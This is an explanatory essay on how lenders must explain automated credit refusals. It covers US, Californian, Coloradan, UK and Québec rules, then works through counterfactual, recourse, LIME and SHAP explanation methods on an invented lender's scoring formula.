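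A lender that refuses anyone with a particular mark on their record, such as a bankruptcy, must disclose that specific factor. This is the closest the commentary comes to a counterfactual explanation, because the applicant learns that one fact was enough to rule her out, though she still can't tell whether she would have been approved without it.

### Why a sample form may not be enough

Regulation B includes sample notices that list common reasons for the lender to tick. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations, lenders may use these notices or design their own, and "proper use" of the samples satisfies the duty to give reasons.

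If the form doesn't list the factor the lender relied on, the lender has to add it or tick "other" and explain, because ticking the nearest box is not proper use of the form. The regulation gives the example of a lender that considers references from banks but disregards those from finance companies. That lender should write "insufficient bank references", even though the form offers "insufficient credit references". An applicant who saw the broader phrase might get a reference that the lender would ignore.

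The standard lists of reasons for denying credit date from a time when lenders scored applicants on a few familiar facts. A lender whose model uses applicants' professions or the shops where they spend money may refuse them for reasons that no standard list contains.

### Two lawful ways to choose the reasons

To find the principal reasons in a scoring system, the lender needs a reference applicant. The commentary describes two acceptable comparisons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score. Or it can use the average for all applicants, including those it refused.

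The invented lender, with its weights of 20, 5 and 10 and its threshold of 60, gave its applicant 35 points. Suppose that applicants who just passed average 2,500 euros in earnings, four years in the job and one loan, while all applicants together average 2,000 euros, three years and no loans.

| | Income | Years in job | Open loans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 40 | 5 | −10 | 35 |
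| Average points of those who just passed | 50 | 20 | −10 | 60 |
| Her shortfall against them | 10 | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| Average points of all applicants | 40 | 15 | 0 | 55 |
| Her shortfall against them | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The lender can lawfully give the applicant different principal reasons for the same refusal by the same formula, depending on whom it compares her with. The reasons are length of employment and income if it compares her with people who just passed, but number of open loans replaces income if it compares her with all applicants.

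She may look for better-paid work if the notice names her income, or pay off her debt if it names her loans. If the loan record is out of date, only the notice that mentions loans gives her a reason to check it. Correcting the record would not be enough to get her this loan, but it would matter for her next application.

The two comparisons also differ in whether making up the shortfalls would get her the loan. Her shortfalls always add up to the gap between her total and the reference applicant's. She is 25 points below the threshold, and her shortfalls against people who just passed add up to 25, so she would get the loan if she matched them on income and tenure. If she matched the average applicant on tenure and loans, she would reach 55 and the lender would refuse her again. The comparison with people who just passed therefore seems better for recourse. She still could not work out how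 much has to change, because a notice can name the factors without giving amounts.

The commentary lets lenders choose between the two averages and calculate them either when they develop the system or while they use it, so the comparison group can be years old. If average income among all applicants rose to 2,600 euros, her income shortfall would go from 0 to 12 points and become the largest of the three, with no change in her application or the formula. The commentary does not require the lender to tell her which comparison it used.

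A lender may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison. This standard is loose because the two comparisons can disagree about which factors to list. It is also hard to apply to many machine-learning models, because both comparisons assume that each factor has its own points. When inputs interact, lenders need another way to divide the score among them, such as Shapley values, a form of feature attribution.

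### Key factors behind a credit score

A refused applicant often gets a further list of factors under a different statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). This act requires a notice whenever someone takes adverse action based wholly or partly on a consumer report, typically a credit bureau's file on a person (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). The requirement also applies outside lending, such as to employers and landlords who use these reports.

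If a lender used a credit score in refusing an applicant, the notice must include the score and up to four "key factors" that lowered it, or up to five if the number of recent inquiries was one of them. The act defines key factors as the elements that adversely affected the person's score, listed in order of their effect on it, but does not specify a reference applicant for measuring that effect.

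The key factors behind a credit score can differ from the principal reasons for a refusal. A bureau might report high card balances as the main factor in an applicant's score, while the bank refused her because she had just changed jobs, which the score did not take into account. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender does not satisfy ECOA by listing the key factors. Disclosing that it consulted a credit report is not enough either. If the lender refused her because of unpaid debts in that report, it must give those debts as the reason.

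An American applicant gets both lists from the lender, while a European one may have to ask the bureau and the bank separately. The American applicant can also get a free copy of the report behind the decision and dispute errors in it with the bureau, so the FCRA is the more useful of the two statutes for someone whose record is wrong.

### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 rule

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it concluded that a lender must give specific reasons however complex its algorithm, and cannot defend an inadequate notice by saying that its model is too opaque to understand. Circular 2023-03 covered the sample forms. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of how she spent money, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the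 lender would have to describe the spending that counted against her.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents that the bureau withdrew that day through a single notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). According to the notice, as quoted by the trade body America's Credit Unions in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but the bureau should not enforce or rely on the guidance while it continues its review.

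The withdrawal did not change lenders' duties, because the circulars only interpreted existing ones. The rule against simply checking the closest listed reason is in the regulation's appendix, and the rule that reasons must match the factors scored is in the official commentary, which the bureau did not withdraw. Applicants can also bring their own lawsuits against lenders under ECOA, and the National Consumer Law Center has published advice for lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC, 2025). But applicants have lost a clear federal statement that using an opaque model does not excuse a lender from these duties, and the bureau is now less likely to act on that principle.

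The bureau then amended Regulation B itself in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. NCLC lists three major changes. The rule narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and takes the position that ECOA does not cover disparate impact, in which a practice is neutral on its face but falls more heavily on a protected group. None of these changes concerns the statement of reasons. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, reports that the bureau adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

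The change does affect what an applicant can do with the reasons she receives. If one of those reasons is a factor that mostly disadvantages one ethnic group, the lender must still disclose it, but under the bureau's interpretation its unequal effect alone no longer violates ECOA.

### California

Two states have rules on automated decisions that cover more than credit, and both sets of rules apply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares them in *A view from DC*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

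California's rules are part of its consumer privacy law and apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds. They cover only systems that "substantially replace" human decision-making, meaning that no human takes part when the business turns the output into a significant decision. A reviewer counts as taking part only if she knows how to interpret the output, considers it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A loan officer who clicks "confirm" on every refusal would not exempt a lender from the rules.

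A person covered by the rules can ask what the system was for, how it processed her information to generate its output, and how the business used that output. The answer can include the system's parameters and her own result, but the rules do not require a short list of principal reasons. The state's privacy law uses the same phrase as the GDPR, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the rules apply it to the individual case, much as the CJEU did in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An applicant might learn that her score was 35 and how the lender arrived at it.

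Before using the system, the business must also tell people which categories of information affect the output and whether the output is the only factor in the decision. With some exceptions, mostly for admissions and hiring, it must let them either opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

Few refused borrowers will benefit from California's rules on automated decisions, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal financial privacy statute, which includes most of what a bank collects for a loan application. The rules are likely to matter more to job applicants, tenants and students.

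### Colorado

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI. It would have required organisations to disclose the principal reasons for an adverse decision, but it never took effect. The legislature replaced it with a narrower act that the governor signed on 14 May 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's new act, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies when an automated system "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. This threshold is much lower than California's. The system's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, but a human can still make the final decision.

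After an adverse outcome, the organisation has 30 days to send a plain-language description of the decision and of the system's role in it. It must also explain how to find out which types of personal data the system used and where they came from, how to correct wrong data, and how to get a human review, which is available only as far as it is commercially reasonable. The phrase "principal reasons" does not appear among these duties, so an organisation could read the act as allowing it to write that an automated score counted for half of the decision without mentioning what lowered the score.

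The act leaves the details to the state attorney general, whose office published draft rules in August 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would bring back the principal reasons. "Internal standards or policies" would be too vague, as under Regulation B, but "credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough.

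In several places the draft asks for more than Regulation B does:

- If a reason rests on an inference, the notice must identify the inference and the data behind it. A rejected job applicant might learn that the employer inferred her socioeconomic status from her employment history and where she lived.
- If a reason rests on a score, the notice must state the score and the underlying data. The draft's example is a tenant who pays a double deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100 for property damage.
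- If information was missing, the notice must list what the organisation would need in order to decide.

The draft also adopts the withdrawn 2022 circular's position that an organisation does not comply if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons why its system influenced the decision. Read strictly, this would rule out models whose workings their operators can only approximate. However, neither the act nor the draft requires anyone to disclose a trade secret. An organisation that withholds information for this reason only has to notify the person.

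The department issued a revised draft on 6 October, and the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, responded three weeks later. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects to a presumption that a system influenced a decision whenever its output agrees with the outcome, because a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. The objection has some force. But the revised draft lets organisations rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, and they are far better placed than the applicant to know what the reviewer did.

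The Chamber also wants to keep final scores out of the data that people can request, because a score could help someone reverse-engineer the model. This is a real risk for simple formulas, since three applicants with suitably different figures could pool their scores and solve for the invented lender's three weights. A model with thousands of parameters would be much harder to reconstruct this way. The Chamber also argues that fixed threshold rules written by people should not count as covered technology, which might exempt the invented lender.

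Lenders that already send ECOA notices don't need to send a second letter if the notice also meets the act's requirements. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must give the organisation 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists final rules as due before 1 January 2027. The wording on principal reasons could still change. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay the act itself. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as its starting date.

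### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened the part on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by solely automated means without relying on one of the three exceptions that still apply in the EU. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's health or ethnicity.

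Under the British act, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. The organisation must then have safeguards that give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The act requires slightly more here than the EU's Article 22(3), which does not include information in its list of safeguards. But the act does not mention reasons, and "information about the decision" could mean anything from a bare notification to a full account.

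Articles 13 to 15 of the UK GDPR still require meaningful information about the logic involved, but how much they require is less certain than in the EU. The CJEU decided SCHUFA and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* after the UK had left the EU, so British courts may take the judgments into account but do not have to follow them. A British lender could still argue that a general description of its scoring system is enough, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued about the original text of the GDPR in 2017.

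### Québec

Since September 2023, Québec's private-sector privacy law has explicitly required businesses to give reasons for decisions based exclusively on automated processing, and public bodies in the province have a similar duty. The business must tell the person that it made such a decision no later than when it informs her of the result. If she asks, it must also tell her which personal information it used, "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters" that led to the decision, and that she has a right to have the information corrected. She must be able to put her case to a member of staff who can review the decision.

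This wording combines the American idea of principal reasons with something closer to the French duty to disclose parameters. The invented lender would have to name the factors that counted most against its applicant and, on a broad reading, also give her the weights of 20, 5 and 10. The law does not define "parameters", so a business could argue that listing the inputs is enough.

Québec's law also does not specify how to decide which factors are principal. A Québec lender must choose a reference applicant, as an American lender must, but has no commentary to narrow the choice. Because the law covers only decisions based "exclusively" on automated processing, it excludes grey-band cases, in which an officer reviews the file. In those cases, an American lender would owe reasons from both the score and the officer's assessment.

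None of the laws in this section expressly requires a counterfactual explanation. What they ask for instead varies:

| Law | Reasons | Logic | Steps | What would have changed the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Specific principal reasons | No | No | No |
| FCRA | Key factors behind the credit score | No | No | No |
| California | No separate list | Yes, on request | How the system processed the person's data | No |
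| Colorado | The decision and the system's role; principal reasons under the August draft | No | No | No, but the August draft covers automatic-denial factors and missing information |
| United Kingdom | Information about the decision | Yes | Not expressly | No |
| Québec | Reasons and principal factors, on request | Principal parameters | No | No |

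## How the methods compute their explanations

None of the laws described so far prescribes an algorithm. A lender that has to find the main reasons for a refusal, or wants to tell an applicant what would have changed the result, usually relies on software. The software's designers have already settled some questions the law leaves open, such as which of many possible changes to report.

Most current methods descend from a handful of papers published between 2016 and 2020. Some search for counterfactuals, and others compute feature attributions.

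The invented lender's model is small enough to check both kinds of explanation by hand. It computes a score of 20 × monthly income in thousands of euros + 5 × years in the job − 10 × open loans, and approves anyone who scores at least 60. The applicant earns 2,000 euros a month, has been in her job for one year and has one open loan. She scores 35, which is 25 points short.

### Searching for a different result

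To train a model, developers hold the data fixed and adjust the model's weights until its predictions fit. Wachter and colleagues turned this around. They hold the weights fixed and adjust one person's data until the model returns the result she wanted. If x is her real data and y′ is the target result, the program looks for the changed data x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the changed data. The first term grows as that output moves away from the target, and the second, d, measures how far the changed data are from the real data. The number λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second.

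The program begins with a low λ and raises it until the output is close enough to the target. Suppose the invented lender sets the target at 60 and counts a change of 1,000 euros, one year or one loan as a distance of 1. With λ at 0.01, the best compromise is an income of 3,125 euros, which scores 57.5 and is still refused. With λ at 1, the income is about 3,249 euros and the score is just under 60. The result always falls slightly short of the target, so the lender has to round the income up to 3,250 euros before telling the applicant what would have been enough.

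Simple algebra would find the answer for this formula, but it doesn't work for a neural network, so the program moves step by step in whatever direction lowers the total. It can get stuck at a point where every small step raises the total, even though a better answer exists further away. To reduce this risk, Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and keep the best result. They suggest that the other results can serve as alternative explanations.

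### What counts as near

The distance function determines which of the many ways to reach 60 the program reports. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which the lender calculates as the median of past applicants' distances from the feature's median. A change counts for less if applicants differ widely on that feature.

The table compares four routes to approval. The first column of distances uses the simple count from above. The other two columns use median absolute deviations within two imaginary groups of applicants. The deviations are 500 euros, four years and one loan in group A, and 500 euros, one year and two loans in group B.

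| Change that brings the score to 60 | Simple count | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 3,250 euros | **1.25** | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Six years in the job | 5 | **1.25** | 5 |
| No loans and an income of 2,750 euros | 1.75 | 2.5 | **2** |
| No loans and four years in the job | 4 | 1.75 | 3.5 |

The program chooses a different route under each measure, although the applicant, the formula and the threshold are the same. With a simple count, the result also depends on the units. If the lender recorded income in euros instead of thousands of euros, a raise of 1,250 euros would count as 1,250 instead of 1.25, and the program would choose the last route.

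Dividing by the median absolute deviation puts features with different units on a common scale, but the deviation measures how much people differ, not how easily one person can change. In group A, tenure varies so much that five more years in the job counts as a small change, even though it would take an applicant five years to make.

All the distances in the table add up the separate changes. This favours answers that alter few features, because the program puts as much of the change as it can into whichever feature gains the most points per unit of distance. Adding up the squares of the changes instead favours answers that spread the change over several features. With squares and the simple units, the nearest approval for our applicant is an income of 2,952 euros, 1.24 years in the job and 0.52 open loans, which is impossible because the number of loans must be whole.

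Wachter and colleagues had the same problem when they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For each of five students, they searched for changes to these inputs that would produce an average prediction. With squared distances in raw units, the search gave fractional and negative values for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1. When they restricted race to those two values, the search returned an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. With their recommended distance, it changed only exam scores and, for the two Black students, race.

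Those two answers are evidence that the network's predictions depended on race, but the other three don't show that race was irrelevant for those students. A counterfactual reveals only some of the inputs a result depends on, so a lender can't prove that a protected characteristic played no part by pointing to a counterfactual that leaves it out.

### Several answers at once

A single nearest answer may be one that the applicant can't use. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced a method called DiCE that searches for a whole set of answers together. It minimises

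average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the person − λ₂ × diversity

To measure diversity, the program computes 1 / (1 + distance) for each pair of answers, puts the results in a table and takes the table's determinant, which is zero when two rows are the same. For two answers, the determinant is one minus the square of the value computed for that pair.

The answers "income of 3,250 euros" and "income of 3,200 euros and 1.2 years in the job" both reach 60, but the diversity of the pair is only about 0.17, using group B's deviations and averaging over the three features as DiCE does. Pairing the first answer with "six years in the job" gives about 0.92, so DiCE would select that pair unless its greater distance from the applicant outweighed the gain in diversity.

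DiCE also uses a different penalty for missing the target score. If the target is 60, a squared penalty is the same for a score of 65 as for one of 55, though only the second leads to a refusal. Mothilal and colleagues use a penalty that falls to zero once the output is on the desired side of the threshold by a fixed margin.

Someone still has to set the two weights, and *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) lists defaults of 0.5 for closeness and 1.0 for diversity. With these defaults, every answer was valid on consumer loan data, but as few as 68 percent were valid in one configuration on hospital data. The original search also needed a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs, which rules out decision trees. According to *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022), the DiCE library also offers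 random sampling, a lookup in the training data and a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best candidates.

### What is missing from a case

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar search, but its contrastive explanation method explains a result by naming both features that are present and features that are absent. In the paper's medical example, a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, which fit both flu and pneumonia. The doctor diagnoses flu because the patient has no sputum or chills. Sputum and chills are the pertinent negatives, the features that must be absent for the diagnosis to hold.

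To find pertinent negatives, the program looks for the smallest addition δ to the case that would change its class. It minimises

c × miss + β × (sum of the sizes of the additions) + (sum of their squares) + γ × implausibility

The miss is how far the original class still leads the best alternative. The researchers compute the implausibility term with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress real cases and rebuild them. It rebuilds unusual cases badly, so a large error in rebuilding the altered case suggests that the case is unrealistic. If they have too little data to train an autoencoder, they drop the term.

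A second search finds the pertinent positives, the smallest part of the case that would receive the same class on its own.

The researchers tested the method on a large company's invoices, which a neural network sorted into low, medium and high risk. Experts reviewed the explanations for 45 invoices and accepted about 95 percent of the pertinent negatives and 90 percent of the pertinent positives. In one case, a registered vendor had billed for a risky type of goods, and the network rated the invoice as medium risk. The pertinent negative was that the vendor did not appear on any list of forbidden parties. The expert agreed that being on such a list would have blocked the invoice.

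"Absent" is easy to define for an invoice, where each warning sign either applies or doesn't, but harder to define for a loan application. If zero means absent, the method can identify income and years in the job as things our applicant lacks. But it only allows additions, so it can never produce an explanation that involves repaying a loan, unless the lender records "has no loans" as a separate feature.

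The set of pertinent positives is empty for this applicant. Someone with no income, no job and no loans would score 0 and also be refused, so none of her data is needed to produce a refusal. This result is correct by the method's definition but useless to her. The lender could use a typical applicant's figures as the neutral starting point instead of zero, but it would then have to decide who is typical.

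### Changes a person can make

A search that finds no counterfactual may have missed one, so the applicant doesn't learn whether approval was possible. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) presents a method that can prove an applicant has no way to get approved. It works for linear models, which compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, as the invented lender's model does.

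They search over actions, meaning sets of changes a person could make, and look for the action a that minimises

cost(a), provided that f(x + a) is an approval and a is among the actions open to her

The lender or an auditor defines which actions are available to an applicant. For example, age cannot decrease, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and the number of credit cards must be a whole number.

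For each feature, the program lists a limited number of permitted changes, including no change at all. It then picks one option per feature to reach the total score needed for approval with the least effort. This is an integer programming problem. Standard solvers systematically rule out whole groups of combinations, so they return either the action that takes the least effort or a proof that no permitted action would lead to approval. In the reported experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second per person.

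Suppose the applicant can repay her loan and could earn at most 2,500 euros, but needs the money now. Her highest possible score is 50 + 5 = 55, so the solver would report that she has no recourse. If she can wait a year, she can reach exactly 60.

Ustun and colleagues measure the cost of an action in percentiles. One of their measures is the largest shift in any single feature, so if the lowest cost of a successful action is 0.25, every successful action moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles. Another assigns a higher cost to moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income than from the 50th to the 55th. By default, both treat percentile changes in different features as equally hard, but an expert can adjust this.

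To produce a list of options, which the researchers call a flipset, the program finds the easiest action, excludes that combination of features and solves the problem again. In their credit card data, one refused customer could have been approved by raising her latest payment from $0 to $790, or by paying $515 and having one more month with a zero balance.

The researchers also ran the method on everyone a model refused. They trained several models on data from 30,000 credit card customers. The models had similar accuracy, but some used fewer features. With the models that used the most features, everyone had a way to get approved. With some of the others, not everyone did, because those models relied on whether a person had ever defaulted, which nobody can undo. The researchers suggested using whether the person had defaulted recently instead.

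Auditors can also look for changes that would help a whole group of refused applicants. *Global Counterfactual Explanations* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2022) speeds up an existing method that finds a short list of if-then rules describing such changes. On one dataset of home-equity loan applications, the new version took five minutes to reach a level of accuracy that took the original more than 18 hours. These rules are less useful to an individual applicant, because they may not fit her circumstances. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) instead includes limits specific to each person in the search.

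Ustun and colleagues' proof of impossibility does not apply to more complicated models. A lender could approximate such a model with a linear one near the applicant's case and might find useful changes that way, but failing to find any would not prove that none exist.

Flipsets list only the features to change, so a person can follow the advice, unknowingly change something else, and be refused again.

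### Actions and their side effects

This could easily happen to our applicant. Suppose the lender tells her that an income of 3,250 euros would have been enough, and she finds a new job at that salary. Her time in the job falls to zero, her score is 65 + 0 − 10 = 55, and the lender refuses her again. She needed a new job paying 3,500 euros, or another year in the one she found. A raise to 3,250 euros from her old employer would also have worked.

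*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) proposed searching for interventions instead of changed inputs. An intervention sets one quantity and lets the effects spread to others. To predict those effects, the program needs a structural causal model, which is a set of equations describing how each quantity depends on its causes. Each equation also has a remainder term for whatever else is particular to the person.

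In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches 225,000 dollars. Someone with a salary of 75,000 dollars and a balance of 25,000 has only 200,000. If everything else stays the same, this person needs a salary of 100,000 or a balance of 30,000. But suppose people save 30 percent of their salary. The program then works out the effect of a raise in three steps:

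1. It calculates the personal remainder. Thirty percent of 75,000 is 22,500, so the other 2,500 dollars in the account came from elsewhere.
2. It sets the salary to the proposed value, 85,000 dollars.
3. It recalculates the balance as 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000 dollars.

The new total is 85,000 + 140,000 = 225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough, compared with $25,000 under the ordinary counterfactual. Here a side effect reduces the raise needed, whereas in our applicant's case a side effect undid her efforts. Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes in a counterfactual is guaranteed to work, in general, only if the changed quantities do not affect any others.

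They also tested the method on German credit data. For one 32-year-old man, an ordinary search in effect recommended waiting six years, while their method recommended waiting one year and borrowing 800 dollars less, which would also shorten his repayment period. Across 50 people who were refused credit, the actions from earlier methods required on average 39 percent more effort than theirs for one type of model and 65 percent more for another. The researchers estimated their causal equations from the same kind of data with linear regression, so these reductions are real only if the equations are right.

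They mention the new job as a problem for future work, because it changes income and length of employment in a single step. For our applicant, the lender could treat "get a raise" and "change jobs" as separate actions and add a rule that changing jobs resets her length of employment. The program would then recommend a raise to 3,250 euros or a new job at 3,500 euros. If she repaid her loan first, a new job at 3,000 euros would be enough.

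Wachter and colleagues knew that their method ignored such connections. They accepted this because accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public, and because people can use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes. If a clerk typed the applicant's income wrongly, correcting it would not reset her years in the job, so an ordinary counterfactual can correctly show whether the error mattered. An explanation that is sound for contesting a decision can still mislead someone about what to change to get a better one.

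### Newer work on recourse

Much later work has tried to make causal methods more realistic. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) describes fully specified causal models as too demanding for most practical uses. It also drops the assumption that a person's hidden circumstances stay the same after she acts. In the savings example, the remainder of 2,500 dollars would no longer be fixed, because someone who moves to a more expensive city for a better salary may well save less than the equation predicts.

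*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) separates causal recourse, which aims to change the decision, from improvement-focused recourse, which aims to improve the actual outcome that the model predicts, such as repayment in lending. Someone who moves a debt to an account the lender can't see may improve her score without becoming more likely to repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models how a recommended action affects both a person's data and the outcome, but still assumes that the causal model is known.

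Some newer prediction systems don't fit the original set-up because they use in-context learning: they classify a new case from labelled examples supplied alongside it, without further training. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) points out that the classical methods assume a fixed, trained model. With in-context learning, a lender could change the income an applicant needs just by supplying different examples.

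Researchers have also begun to change the models themselves. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) trains models so that their counterfactuals are more plausible and easier to act on. In credit scoring, *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) argues that there has been too little work on training models so that different groups need similar effort to get approved, while also examining credit risk and profit.

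### A simple model near one case

Feature attribution starts from the data as they are. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the best-known methods, LIME, which approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near a single case. The program works in four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the case.
2. It runs the original model on each copy and records the output.
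3. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the real case, according to the formula exp(−D²/σ²).
4. It fits a simple model to the recorded outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few features, with nearby copies counting most.

LIME minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). The first term measures how poorly the simple model g approximates the original model f under the weights π, and the second penalises complexity in g. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

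Ribeiro and colleagues mainly used LIME on text and images, where the altered copies leave out some of the words or image patches. LIME showed that one classifier, which distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 percent accuracy, relied partly on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject.

The invented lender's score is already a weighted sum, so a fit on small changes in the applicant's three figures would give the weights the score uses: 20, 5 and −10. Every other applicant would get the same three numbers. They are useful for describing how the score responds to changes, but they don't show what kept this applicant's score down.

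The result is less clear-cut if the lender fits LIME to the decisions instead of the scores. The number σ determines how quickly a copy's weight shrinks with distance. If σ is small, nearly every copy with much weight is also refused, and all three fitted weights come out near zero. If σ is larger, some approvals also count, and the fitted weights then depend on which copies the program happened to draw and how it weighted them. Such choices are one reason repeated explanations can differ.

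Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a model may be so irregular, even near a single case, that no weighted sum can approximate it well. They suggest measuring how well the weighted sum fits and showing the result to the user.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of the same form: a starting value plus one number for each feature. They then proved that only one way of assigning those numbers meets three conditions:

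- The starting value and the numbers add up to the model's actual output.
- A feature that is missing from the case gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number does not fall.

The numbers that meet these conditions are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee called their method SHAP. For a model with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

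φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features other than i, and |S| is the number of features in the group. In the version that suits credit refusals best, v(S) is the score of a hypothetical person who has the applicant's values for the features in S and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i switches from the reference applicant's value to the applicant's. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible switching orders in which the features in S, and no others, switch before i.

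For the invented lender, the order makes no difference, because switching income from the reference's value to the applicant's always changes the score by 20 times the difference, whatever the other features are. The shares add up to one, so each Shapley value is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference's.

In the previous section, the people who just passed averaged 2,500 euros in earnings, four years in the job and one loan. Against that reference, our applicant's values are

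- income: 20 × (2 − 2.5) = −10
- years in the job: 5 × (1 − 4) = −15
- open loans: −10 × (1 − 1) = 0

They add up to −25, the gap between her 35 points and the reference's 60. Apart from the minus signs, these are the shortfalls a lender would list under the first of the CFPB's two comparisons. Using the average of all applicants as the reference gives the second list in the same way.

Shapley values are more useful when inputs interact. Suppose the lender deducts another 12 points from anyone who earns less than 2,200 euros and has spent less than two years in the job. Our applicant's score falls to 23. If we switch income first, it accounts for −10 and job tenure for −27, because the extra deduction applies only once both are low. If we switch tenure first, it accounts for −15 and income for −22. The Shapley values are the averages, −16 for income and −21 for tenure.

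Each feature thus gets half of the 12-point deduction. This split is reasonable, but it could mislead an applicant who wants advice, because fixing either feature alone would restore all 12 points.

### What a Shapley value of zero means

The zero for open loans means only that the applicant has as many loans as the people who just passed. Her loan still lowers her score by ten points, and repaying it would lower the income she needs from 3,250 to 2,750 euros. A lender that lists the largest shortfalls would leave loans out of its reasons, so she might never learn that repaying hers would help.

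Some programs build this gap into the search for counterfactuals. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (Rathi, 2019) proposed changing only the features whose Shapley values count against the desired result. If the invented lender followed this rule with the just-passing reference, the program would never test whether repaying the loan would help. The two kinds of method can be combined, but a feature's contribution to the gap between two people is a poor guide to whether changing it would help.

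### Filling in the missing features

SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, averages the model's output over the values that features outside S take among people who match the applicant on the features in S, rather than comparing the applicant with one reference person. If people with long tenure tend to earn more, the applicant's single year in the job already lowers the expected income. An input that the model never uses can then receive a nonzero number because it is correlated with one that the model does use.

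Such averages are hard to estimate, so programs often assume that the features are independent. If the model is also a weighted sum, the method amounts to comparing the applicant with the average person. Two lenders can therefore both use SHAP and report different numbers for the same person and model.

The number of groups S also grows quickly, to more than a billion for a model with 30 inputs. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP avoids running the model on every group. It uses a sample of groups and fits a weighted sum to the results, much as LIME does. They proved that one way of weighting the groups makes the fit return Shapley values, so users don't have to choose a σ. The values are only estimates when the fit uses a sample.

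Researchers working on credit refusals have largely gone back to comparing the applicant with a specific reference. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) compares the refused applicant with a reference point that the model would accept. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) uses real applicants who passed as references and sorts the inputs into six groups of related features. Computing the group values exactly then takes only 64 model runs per reference.

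Grouping makes the calculation manageable but the reasons vaguer. If the group for revolving credit, such as credit cards, counts against an applicant, the group's value doesn't show the lender whether her balance is too high or her limit too low. The same paper notes that the Shapley formula does not determine which reference applicants to use. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the American regulatory examples also allow different approaches.

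### The question behind each method

All of these methods can give our applicant a correct answer, but they are answers to different questions.

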